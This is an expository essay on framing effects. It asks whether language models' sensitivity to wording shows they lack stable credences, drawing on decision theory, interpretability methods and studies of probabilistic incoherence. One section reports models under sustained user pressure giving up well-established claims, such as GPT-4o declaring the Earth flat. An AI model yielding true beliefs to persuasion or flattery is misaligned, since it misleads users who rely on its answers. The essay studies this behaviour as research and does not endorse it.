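# Framing sensitivity as evidence about whether language models hold stable beliefs

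## Framing effects, credences and what a choice reveals

A framing effect is a change in choice or judgement when different words describe the same facts. The standard demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked university students in the United States and Canada to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 saw the programmes described by lives saved (a gain frame), and another group of 155 saw them described by lives lost (a loss frame).

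| Frame | Programme | What it does | Expected survivors | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | A | 200 people will be saved | 200 | 72% |
| Gain | B | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that none will | 1/3 × 600 = 200 | 28% |
| Loss | C | 400 people will die | 600 − 400 = 200 | 22% |
| Loss | D | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 1/3 × 600 = 200 | 78% |

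A and C are the same programme, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, and B and D are the same gamble. On average, 200 people survive under each of the four. Yet 72% of students took the certain option in gain wording and 22% in loss wording. The framing gap, which is the difference between how often people choose an option under gain wording and under loss wording, is therefore 50 percentage points. Each student saw only one version, so nobody visibly changed their mind. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they seen the other version.

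A person may reasonably prefer 200 certain survivors to a one-in-three chance of 600, or the reverse. But a consistent person would not switch when only the description changes. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) discusses this requirement, usually called description invariance. The 1981 gap was unusually large. The review cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of this type, in which 63% chose the sure option when it was framed as a gain and 41% when it was framed as a loss. It also cites a later study that varied the subject matter, stakes and probabilities and found an average gap of about 26 percentage points.

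Language models show the effect too. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports that six models given problems of the same form chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The dispute is over what such a gap shows, and whether a system whose answers change with the wording can have a stable degree of belief about anything.

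### Prospect theory and the kinds of framing

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of choice under risk, published two years earlier. It departs from the standard theory of rational choice in two ways. First, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The value function v flattens as gains or losses grow, so the step from $10 to $20 matters more than the step from $110 to $120. Second, people multiply each value by a decision weight w(p) instead of the probability p. A prospect that yields x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise no change is then worth w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y).

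In the disease problem, the wording sets the reference point: "saved" makes survivors gains from a starting point of 600 deaths, while "die" makes deaths losses from a starting point where everyone lives. Kühberger quotes a later estimate of the value function in which a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. If the probabilities are left unweighted for simplicity, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 106 and the gamble about 93, so the certain option is preferred. In terms of losses, 400 certain deaths are worth about −439 and the gamble about −418, so the gamble is preferred. The curvature of the value function produces this reversal, and decision weights add to it because people give moderate and high probabilities less than their face value. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the greater force of losses compared with equal gains. It multiplies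 the values of both loss options, so it doesn't affect which is preferred, although people often credit loss aversion with the whole effect.

A decision weight is not a belief. Someone can be sure that the chance is exactly one in three and still give it less weight than one third when choosing. Prospect theory therefore accounts for the reversal without any change in what people think likely, and Tversky and Kahneman limited their formal treatment to problems that state the probabilities outright. (The theory has rivals. Kühberger describes a comparison of four models in which most people's choices fitted a hybrid.)

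*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguishes three types of framing. The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, where the wording affects willingness to take a risk. In attribute framing, the wording describes a single property of a single thing. In the usual example, from Levin and Gaeth's *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, consumers rated minced beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat", though the difference shrank once they had tasted the meat. Goal framing concerns how persuasive a message is when it stresses the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting. Kühberger finds little consistent evidence for goal-framing effects.

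Describing a treatment as "60% likely to work" or "40% likely to fail" resembles the beef example. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), which tests language models as advisers, uses similar pairs, such as an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of not succeeding. These examples do not involve a choice between a sure thing and a gamble of equal expected value, so the calculation above does not apply to them. Kühberger reports that most researchers explain attribute framing by association, because a positive label brings positive things to mind. A model could be susceptible to attribute framing but not to the framing of choices between sure things and gambles, or the reverse.

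### Credence, utility and the decision threshold

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences are coherent when they obey the rules of probability, such as the rule that credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* shows how breaking this rule can lose money, using the example of a person whose credence is 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. If the person's credences determine how much they will pay for bets, they will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the person spends $105 to receive $100.

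The example assumes that people's bets reflect their beliefs, which isn't always true. The same entry describes a person who hates the anxiety of gambling and refuses a cheap bet on something they are very confident about. Their refusal doesn't reveal their credence. To infer a belief from a choice, an observer also needs to know what the chooser cares about.

Decision theorists represent what someone cares about by utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A doctor who must treat or not treat a patient without knowing whether the patient is ill faces four outcomes, and *The threshold model revisited* assigns a utility to each. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, compared with leaving them untreated, and H the harm of treating someone who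 does not have it. Treatment is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, where p is the probability of disease. The two sides are equal at

p* = H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H).

This p* is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, so the threshold is only 10%. The study presented cases to 41 respondents, nearly all practising physicians, and fewer chose treatment as the threshold rose, as the formula implies. A model that combined expected utility with anticipated regret fitted their decisions better than expected utility alone. So even professionals' thresholds can depend on how they expect a mistake to feel, which wording could plausibly affect.

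Suppose the credence that a patient has kidney disease is 0.30, and missing the disease is twice as bad as a needless test. The threshold for testing is then 1/3, so the recommendation is not to test. Rewording the case to emphasize missed diagnoses changes the recommendation to a test. The rewording may have made a missed case count three times as much as a needless test, which lowers the threshold to 0.25 while the credence stays at 0.30. Or it may have raised the credence to 0.36 while the threshold stayed at 1/3. An observer who sees only the recommendation can't tell which happened, because a single choice shows at most which side of the threshold the credence is on.

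### Four places where a frame could act

A frame could affect a response at four stages: reading the problem, forming a credence, making a decision, and wording the answer.

At the reading stage, the two descriptions lead the model to interpret the facts differently. It might mishandle the negation in "not succeeding". It might also pick up a real hint, since a speaker who mentions failure often has a reason to.

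At the credence stage, the model takes in the same facts from both wordings but reaches different estimates. For example, its estimate of the patient's probability of disease went from 0.30 to 0.36.

At the decision stage, the frame changes the threshold or the value of the outcomes but leaves the credence unchanged. Prospect theory applies mostly to this stage. Tversky and Kahneman divide choice into a framing phase, in which a person settles on the acts and outcomes to consider, and an evaluation phase, so their account also involves the reading stage, but it does not require the credence stage.

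The last step is wording the answer, and a system may have a definite estimate and still express it badly. Suppose a model's credence that a treatment will succeed is 0.6, and the question asks for the chance of failure. If the model tends to produce percentages above 50, it may answer 60 instead of 40 and so misreport a stable belief.

The four stages are a way to sort evidence, and a model may not compute in four separate steps. Some psychologists hold that people construct many of their preferences while answering. If models do the same with beliefs, the credence stage would correspond to nothing in the model.

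The 600-lives problem can show little about the credence stage, because the text supplies the probabilities and describes them as an "exact scientific estimate". If respondents accept those probabilities, their credence that the gamble will succeed is 1/3 in both frames, and the fall from 72% to 22% must have another source. Some respondents may distrust the figures, and their distrust may vary with the wording, but their choices alone are not evidence of that. The same holds for a language model that picks A in one version and D in the other. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, note that some researchers cite contradictory actions under different framings as a sign that models lack internal coherence. When the prompt states the probabilities, that inference also requires evidence that the unstable choice reflects an unstable belief.

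Two of Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios require the model to assume slightly more. In one, a $600,000 reserve fund is at risk. The safe option preserves $200,000 for certain, and the gamble has a "10% to 50%" chance of preserving everything. A model that assumes 20% should value the gamble at $120,000 and refuse it. At 40%, the gamble is worth $240,000, which is more than the safe option. If the frame changed the probability the model assumed, its choice could reverse even though it weighed the outcomes the same way.

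Smolin and Wilder gave models clinical and demographic details of patients from a US national health survey and asked whether each patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease. The details include no probability of disease, so the model has to estimate it. They made 16 different requests about each of 500 patients, some for a probability and some for a decision. Some of the decision requests set the same threshold in different words. In one, they told the model to act above a probability of 33%; in another, to count a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm; and in a third, they offered a bet at 2:1 odds. These are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected utility. If a model's decisions differ between them, the stakes are not the reason, and its answers to the probability requests can be used to check its credence separately.

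### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The network computes a raw score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which their example network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of several paragraphs is the result of many draws.

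Repeated samples from the same prompt therefore differ. A setting called temperature, which divides the scores before softmax, controls how much. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading word's probability to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At temperatures near zero, the model gives the same answer almost every time. Reasoning models can vary more because they write out extended reasoning before they answer, and every sentence of it becomes part of the text that the answer is based on.

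Because a model's answer to the same question can vary randomly, experimenters ask it many times. Chandramouli and Gernand ran each version of each scenario 30 times under each condition, at a temperature of 1.0, starting a new conversation and shuffling the order of the options for every run. Percentages in model experiments are therefore usually shares of runs, rather than shares of people like the 72% in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

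If a model picks the certain option in 70% of runs, its probability of producing that answer is 0.7. This is a fact about its output, not a credence. The model might have a credence of 1/3 that the gamble succeeds, or no credence at all. The size of a framing gap also doesn't measure how much anything changed inside the model. With two possible answers and a temperature of 1, the probability of the safe option is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its score minus the gamble's score. If a change of wording lowers d from 0.85 to −0.85, the share of safe choices falls from 70% to 30%. If it lowers d by the same amount from 5 to 3.3, the share falls from 99% to 96%. Problems modelled on the 1981 original give both options the same expected outcome, and if a model is close to indifferent between them, a small change in d can produce a large framing gap.

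### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model before it answers. Most current language models are stacks of layers. For each token in the text, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer updates these vectors by adding to them. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. It contains what the model has computed so far at that point in the text, although nobody can interpret it just by looking at the numbers.

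A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden states. To build one for truth, a researcher runs many statements labelled true or false through the model and saves the hidden state at the last word of each. The researcher then fits a set of weights, without changing the model, so that a weighted sum of the numbers in each hidden state separates the true statements from the false ones. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the hidden states contain information about truth in an accessible form. In their survey of these methods, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that this does not show whether the model uses that information. Probes are also harder to interpret in framing experiments, because the gain and loss versions contain different words and a probe may respond to the word "die" rather than to an estimate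 of risk.

A causal intervention tests whether a model uses a hidden state by changing that state during processing and measuring whether the output changes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate one method, patching, with the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The experimenter first runs the model normally and saves its hidden states, then runs it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". The experimenter then repeats the noisy run, restoring one saved hidden state at a time. If restoring a state brings "Seattle" back, that state carries information the answer depends on. To study framing, one could copy a hidden state from the loss version into a run on the gain version and see whether the model's choice shifts towards the one it makes in the loss version. Other interventions delete a state, by setting it to zero or to an average,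 or add a chosen direction to it, which is called steering. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) says that patching gives the best evidence of cause but is resource-intensive, and cautions that steering needs a well-chosen direction and may not generalise.

### The competing answers

Suppose a language model recommends a treatment described as 60% likely to work, but gives a more hesitant answer when the same treatment is described as 40% likely to fail. On the no-credence view, this shift is a sign that the model has no stable credence and constructs each answer from the wording of the prompt. On the distortion view, the model has a stable credence, and the frame affects how that credence is turned into an answer. A third view is that the two descriptions convey slightly different information, so giving different answers can be sensible. The conclusion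 may also depend on what counts as a belief. If a system has beliefs whenever assuming that it does predicts its behaviour well enough, a few framing effects may be compatible with having beliefs. A stricter account might require an internal state that stays the same across wordings and helps produce the answer.

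## The view that there is no stable credence behind the answers

The no-credence view has a precedent in psychology. Decades earlier, psychologists found reason to think that people often have no settled preference until someone asks for one.

### Preferences and probabilities constructed on demand

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which people's preferences depended on how the experimenter asked for them. One experiment, run in a Las Vegas casino, used two bets that were each worth 9 chips on average. The P bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The $ bet offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Participants chose one bet and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the P bet put a higher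 price on the $ bet.

Slovic attributes such reversals mainly to the form of the answer. A price is a sum of money, so people asked to name one start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually too little. They give more weight to the probabilities when they choose between bets. In a later study, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were non-monetary, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

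The results don't show whether choosing or pricing is the accurate method, though someone who believes in fixed preferences could reply that one of them reveals the true preference and the other distorts it. Slovic concludes that people often construct both preferences and beliefs while answering. Lichtenstein and Slovic's later book of the same title describes people doing so on the spot from whatever cues are available. For a language model, the wording of the prompt would be such a cue.

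Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, developed a version of this idea for probability. In standard probability theory, probabilities belong to events, so two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. In support theory they belong to descriptions. Each description A has a level of support s(A), which represents the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

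P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Unpacking a description into its parts tends to raise its support, because the parts bring to mind possibilities that the general description did not. Suppose "the patient will go into hospital this year" has a support of 2 and "the patient will stay out of hospital" has a support of 3. The judged probability of a hospital stay is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40. "The patient will go into hospital with heart trouble, an infection, an injury or anything else" describes the same event, but if the list raises its support to 3, the judged probability rises to 0.50, even though the person has learned nothing new about the patient.

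If "will succeed" and "will fail" are the only two descriptions involved, support theory by itself predicts that their judged probabilities sum to 1, because both answers are calculated from the same two amounts of support. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some pairs of complementary judgements that summed to more than 1 and others that summed to less. The same formula could explain these pairs only if the support for failure depended on whether the question was about failure or success.

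### What a pair of incoherent answers proves

Suppose a model, asked in separate conversations, gives a probability of 0.70 that a treatment will succeed and 0.45 that it will fail. These sum to 1.15, so the model is open to the same kind of sure loss as the person with credences of 0.75 and 0.30. If it paid $0.70 for a bet that returns $1 if the treatment succeeds, and $0.45 for a bet that returns $1 if it fails, it would lose $0.15 either way.

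If the model had a single credence c in success and obeyed the rules of probability, it would answer c when asked about success and 1 − c when asked about failure. Its answer about success implies that c is 0.70, while its answer about failure implies that c is 0.55. At most one of these answers can be an accurate report of c.

The credence c could still exist. It could be 0.70, with the word "fail" inflating the other answer, or 0.62, with both answers slightly wrong. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about incoherent reports in general, arguing that either the underlying beliefs break the rules or the measurement method does not capture them accurately. Beliefs that break the rules can also be stable. A model that always answered 0.70 and 0.45, and bet accordingly, would have fixed but exploitable attitudes. *When Agents Say One Thing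 and Do Another* (2026) allows that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent.

The better argument for the no-credence view is that a credence would not explain a model's answers. Observers attribute a credence to someone because one number accounts for many of the things that person says and does. No single number does this for a model if its answers about an event change with every rewording and the wording predicts them better than any such number could.

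The way models work makes this view plausible. Unless software supplies a record of earlier conversations, a model begins each one with the same weights and no memory of its previous answers. Its output also contains no single number that is obviously its credence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that the probability of an answer's first token may not match the answer the model would go on to write, and that an answer's probability is split among the different ways of writing it. But this only shows that a model could lack stable credences. The argument also needs evidence that models' answers are often incoherent by more than a trivial amount.

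### Incoherent probabilities in language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather and half about politics. For a pair such as "rainy" and "cold", they asked separately for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

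P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

The models deviated from zero in the same pattern as people. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms were close to zero, those with one extra plus term were positive, and those with two extra were higher still. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent. All four models are now several generations old.

Credences should also change coherently when evidence arrives. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If two diagnoses each start at 0.5, and a test result has a probability of 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other, observing that result should change the credences to 0.8 and 0.2. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models' updates depart from this rule.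 Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, explain that the comparison uses the model's own stated priors and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses, so it tests whether the model's answers are consistent with one another.

Chen and colleagues had models update on evidence in several ways. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others produced updates that seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. A model's final credence therefore depended partly on the procedure, much as the preferences in the casino did. However, the rule-of-thumb updates often gave better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation, which the researchers take as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is partly wrong. A defender of stable credences could say that a model's direct judgement draws on knowledge missing from the priors and likelihoods it states.

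An experiment by Filbry and colleagues provides some of the best evidence for the no-credence view. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B about future events in 30 scenarios and checked whether the answers followed consistency rules. For example, the probabilities of all possible outcomes should sum to 1, and equivalent descriptions should receive the same probability. When they put related questions in separate chats, the answers broke the rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When they put the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma failed in only one scenario. The models could evidently apply the rules when the chat included their earlier answers. The researchers infer that separate conversations lack a "persistent common representation". However, the failure rates don't measure how far apart the answers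 were.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how incoherent models' probabilities are. They asked 15 models how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall in various ranges, with one question per session, and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. This score is also how far the answers must move to become coherent. For example, answers of 0.70 and 0.45 score 0.075 because lowering each by 0.075 gives 0.625 and 0.375, which sum to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

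Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a mention of the user's morning coffee, made even GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent. Some remarks increased the incoherence about tenfold, but it started so low that this was a rise of only a couple of percentage points.

Some newer models do better on a harder test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models sets of records, such as how often various news sources had been right, and asked related questions in separate calls. In one problem, the correct probability that a source is careful is 0.258. The claim in question has a probability of 0.114 if the source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so its overall probability should be

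0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figure its other answers implied by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. In all seven models, the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives usually summed to within 0.02 of 1, so a pair like 0.70 and 0.45 would have been unusual. These results fit the earlier finding in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) that larger and more capable models update more coherently.

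However, Potash's prompts contain all the evidence, and many state every probability, so a model could answer consistently by repeating the same calculation. The discrepancies grew when prompts used phrases like "most sources are careful" instead of numbers. On the hardest of these problems, Claude Haiku 5.5's answers differed by the equivalent of almost 20 percentage points near the middle of the scale.

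### Beliefs under pressure

If a model builds its answers from the conversation, a long enough conversation might overturn even an answer that seems secure. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested this with five well-established claims, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They denied each claim, then pressed the model for up to 20 turns without offering evidence against it. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model merely repeats its training data, and used its earlier concessions against it. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgement.

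All eight models tested in October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. GPT-4o, urged to trust the user's judgement over its own, replied that the Earth is flat and described a sun that moves overhead like a lamp. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, two of the eight successors tested in February 2026, resisted the early challenges. They gave way only after the researchers argued at length that a system trained on data cannot be certain of anything, and criticised how the models argued.

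This is weaker support for the no-credence view than it may seem. A single lapse in five runs counted as giving way, and the study reports neither how often models gave way nor how people respond to the same script. A philosophy student may suspend judgement about arithmetic at the end of a long argument for scepticism and still count their change with confidence. Some of the prompts also told the model to state the falsehood plainly, so it may have been following instructions. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that models did not always protect these claims. Giving way to such a script also differs from a framing effect, which needs just a few different words in a single prompt.

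Answers can also drift without any argument. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* tested models in a game like twenty questions, in which they secretly picked a target and answered yes or no to guesses. The target shifted as the game went on, as one would expect if the models had never settled on one and were fitting each reply to the conversation so far. But a secret choice is arbitrary, so a model cannot work it out again from the facts, as it might with an estimate of a patient's risk.

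### Whether the argument also applies to people

People fail many of the same tests. At least half of the students in the disease problem would have switched answers if the wording had changed, and preference reversals have persisted despite determined attempts to remove them. Slovic describes how two economists, Grether and Plott, designed experiments in 1979 to discredit the finding but reproduced it instead. If unstable answers were enough to rule out credences, people would have very few, yet most people have some settled degree of confidence that their front door is locked.

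A defender of the no-credence view can limit it to unfamiliar questions. Slovic claims only that people often construct preferences, and much of his evidence comes from unfamiliar bets. He also reports market experiments in which repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency eliminated preference reversals. People may therefore have stable attitudes on familiar matters and improvise on unfamiliar ones. Likewise, a model might have a stable credence that Paris is in France but none about whether a particular patient has kidney disease. This narrower view is easier to defend, but it implies that one framing gap is not enough to show that a model has no stable credences at all.

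The defender could instead argue that people, unlike models, remember what they said last week and can correct a contradiction when they notice it. But the models in Filbry and colleagues' experiment were also mostly consistent when they could see their earlier answers. They lacked memory between conversations, and whether belief requires such memory depends on one's account of belief.

### Noise around a coherent state

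Incoherent answers may also come from a coherent state. Zhu and Griffiths suggest this themselves, borrowing a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes an underlying probability θ for each event, and these probabilities are coherent with one another. To answer a question, the person draws N samples, like tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and blends the result with a prior that favours middling values. With a prior of strength β, the average answer is

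(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

If N is 4 and β is 1, an underlying probability θ of 0.9 gives an average answer of about 0.77. Combinations with one more plus term than minus terms should equal zero, but they come out at β/(N + 2β), or about 0.17. This matches the pattern in the models' answers, but the theory assumes a coherent θ, which nobody has measured.

The Bayesian Sampler cannot explain every mismatch. Its formula gives averages for θ and 1 − θ that sum to 1 for any N and β. A model might say 0.70 and 0.45 once by chance, but if the average sum stayed at 1.15 over many repetitions, this kind of sampling could not be the reason.

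Random variation between repeated runs seems to explain little of the incoherence in at least one model. Andrews and Sarkar found that 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across five repetitions, and that averaging the five reduced the incoherence only modestly. But repeating a prompt can't reveal another kind of noise, in which each rewording moves the answer slightly in an unpredictable direction. Potash therefore asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much inconsistency remained after allowing for the variation among them.

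GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average inconsistency, equivalent to about 6 percentage points near the middle of the scale. GLM's inconsistency scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over wordings would remove most of it. Gemini's varied just as much, but its answers would remain inconsistent after averaging. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also showed substantial inconsistency that persisted across wordings. Noise therefore explains the inconsistency well in only some models. But persistent inconsistency does not establish that a model lacks a stable credence, because a frame could bias reports of a stable credence in the same direction under every wording, and averaging would not remove that bias.

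### What would count against the view

The no-credence view predicts that, on matters the prompt leaves open, a model's answers will depend more on the wording than on any single estimate. Coherent answers to problems that state every number are weak evidence against this view, because arithmetic alone can produce them. Coherent answers to differently worded questions, asked separately and without such numbers, would be stronger evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 came close to giving such answers on Potash's verbal problems, where the estimate of its persistent inconsistency was zero, though the margin of error allowed for about 4 percentage points near the middle of the scale.

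The evidence for a stable credence would be stronger if a probability stated in one conversation predicted the model's decisions in others with different wording and stakes. Smolin and Wilder report that, in the best models, a single stated probability has over 90% of the predictive power of an estimate inferred from many answers. If the credence is stable, new evidence should also change the answers to gain and loss wordings by matching amounts.

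The most direct evidence against this view would be an internal state that stayed the same when the wording changed, and that changed the answers to both versions of the question when researchers altered it. A model that computed the same estimate from the same facts under either wording would have most of what people mean by a stable credence, even if defenders of the no-credence view were right to object that it computes the estimate afresh in every conversation.

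## The view that a stable credence is distorted on its way to the answer

The distortion view holds that a model has one estimate behind its differing answers. If so, the framing must affect the answer late, when the model turns that estimate into a decision or puts it into words.

### Competence, performance and response bias

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from their use of it on a given occasion (performance). A tired speaker who makes a grammatical slip hasn't forgotten the grammar. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models have a similar gap, and compare it to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

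Response bias is a kind of performance error in which a respondent leans towards a particular answer whatever their judgement. People may lean towards "yes", towards the first option in a list, or towards caution. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* gives the example of a person in a dark room who presses a button whenever a faint light appears. When the experimenter introduces a large fine for each missed light, the person presses more often, whether or not there is a light.

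Say the person reports 69% of the lights before the fine and 84% after it, while false alarms rise from 16% to 31%. Signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* summarises, separates an observer's sensitivity from their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before they say "yes". In simple cases, sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

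where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. This gives 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5 before the fine and 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5 after it. The person can tell light from darkness exactly as well as before, but now needs less evidence to press.

### Ten patients and a moving cut-off

Suppose a model's credences that ten patients have a disease are 0.05, 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, 0.35, 0.41, 0.47, 0.58, 0.70 and 0.85. Under gain wording, the model recommends treatment for the three patients above a cut-off of 0.50. Under loss wording, the cut-off falls to 0.30 and the model recommends treatment for six. The framing gap is 30 percentage points, although the model ranks the patients by risk identically in both frames. Only the recommendations for the three patients between 0.30 and 0.50 change.

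The distortion view predicts that patients keep the same ranking in both frames. The share of runs recommending treatment should rise with risk in each frame, and the two shares should differ most for patients near the cut-offs. If the model instead formed each answer anew from the wording, recommendations could change at any level of risk. The patient at 0.05 might gain a recommendation while the patient at 0.85 lost one.

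A preserved ranking doesn't prove that the credences stayed the same. If loss wording multiplied every patient's odds of disease by 2.33 and the cut-off stayed at 0.50, the same six patients would be treated and the ranking by risk would not change. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* describes the same problem in animal experiments. According to an earlier version, *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts*, two experimental conditions can separate biased perception from a biased decision if the researcher knows how the biases in the two conditions are related.

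### Separating a yes-no bias from a moral judgement

If someone asks a language model whether it approves of an act and then, in a new conversation, whether it opposes the act, it may well answer "no" both times. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) investigated whether such answers reflect an unstable moral judgement or a lean towards certain responses. The study used 20 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. It made about 1.35 million separate calls to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with various amounts of reasoning.

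Huang first measured each model's judgement without yes-no questions. For each dilemma, the models rated how acceptable each of two courses of action was, in 24 forms of the question that varied the scale, its direction, the wording and the course being rated. A model's stance on a dilemma is its average rating of one course minus its average rating of the other, on a scale from −1 to +1. Stances typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between forms.

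The yes-no answers were much less steady. Huang asked "Do you APPROVE" and "Do you OPPOSE" versions of each question, with "yes" listed first in some and "no" first in others. A model with a consistent judgement should favour a course equally often whether "yes" or "no" stands for it. The difference between the two rates is 0 for such a model and −1 for one that always says "no". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the difference was −0.91 when "yes" came first and about −0.49 when "no" came first. Half the sum of these figures gives the effect of the word, and half their difference gives the effect of its position:

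word: (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70

position: (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21

The model leaned strongly towards the word "no" and more weakly towards whichever option came last. Huang could not decode about a fifth of its yes-no answers, so the exact sizes of these leanings are uncertain. When the model reasoned before answering, the difference of −0.91 shrank by 0.70, while its average stance moved by only 0.04, which is within the margin of error. The distortion view predicts this pattern of a large change in answers with little change in ratings.

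Huang also fitted a formula that resembles the moving cut-off, but with a gradual transition:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)).

Here p is the probability of favouring a course, θ is the model's stance, m is how far the form of the question moves the tipping point, and s is how gradual the transition is. As in the earlier choice between a safe option and a gamble, a given shift has the most effect when the model is nearly indifferent. Huang found this pattern in paired answers, which agreed on dilemmas where a model had a clear stance and differed in a consistent direction where it was nearly undecided.

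The models' stances also appeared when Huang asked what they would do and offered no answer options. In 97.5% of the replies, the model committed to a course of action, and these choices correlated closely with the ratings (median 0.87 across configurations). Even an unusual stance could be steady. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated a sacrifice at +0.99, while leading models averaged −0.67, and its written answers also favoured the sacrifice.

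This is some of the best evidence for the distortion view, although it concerns moral stances and forms of question rather than credences and gain or loss wording. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". It also cites work suggesting that correcting for a model's general preference often removes the bias, which makes the bias easier to regard as separate from the judgement.

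### When the wording includes "not"

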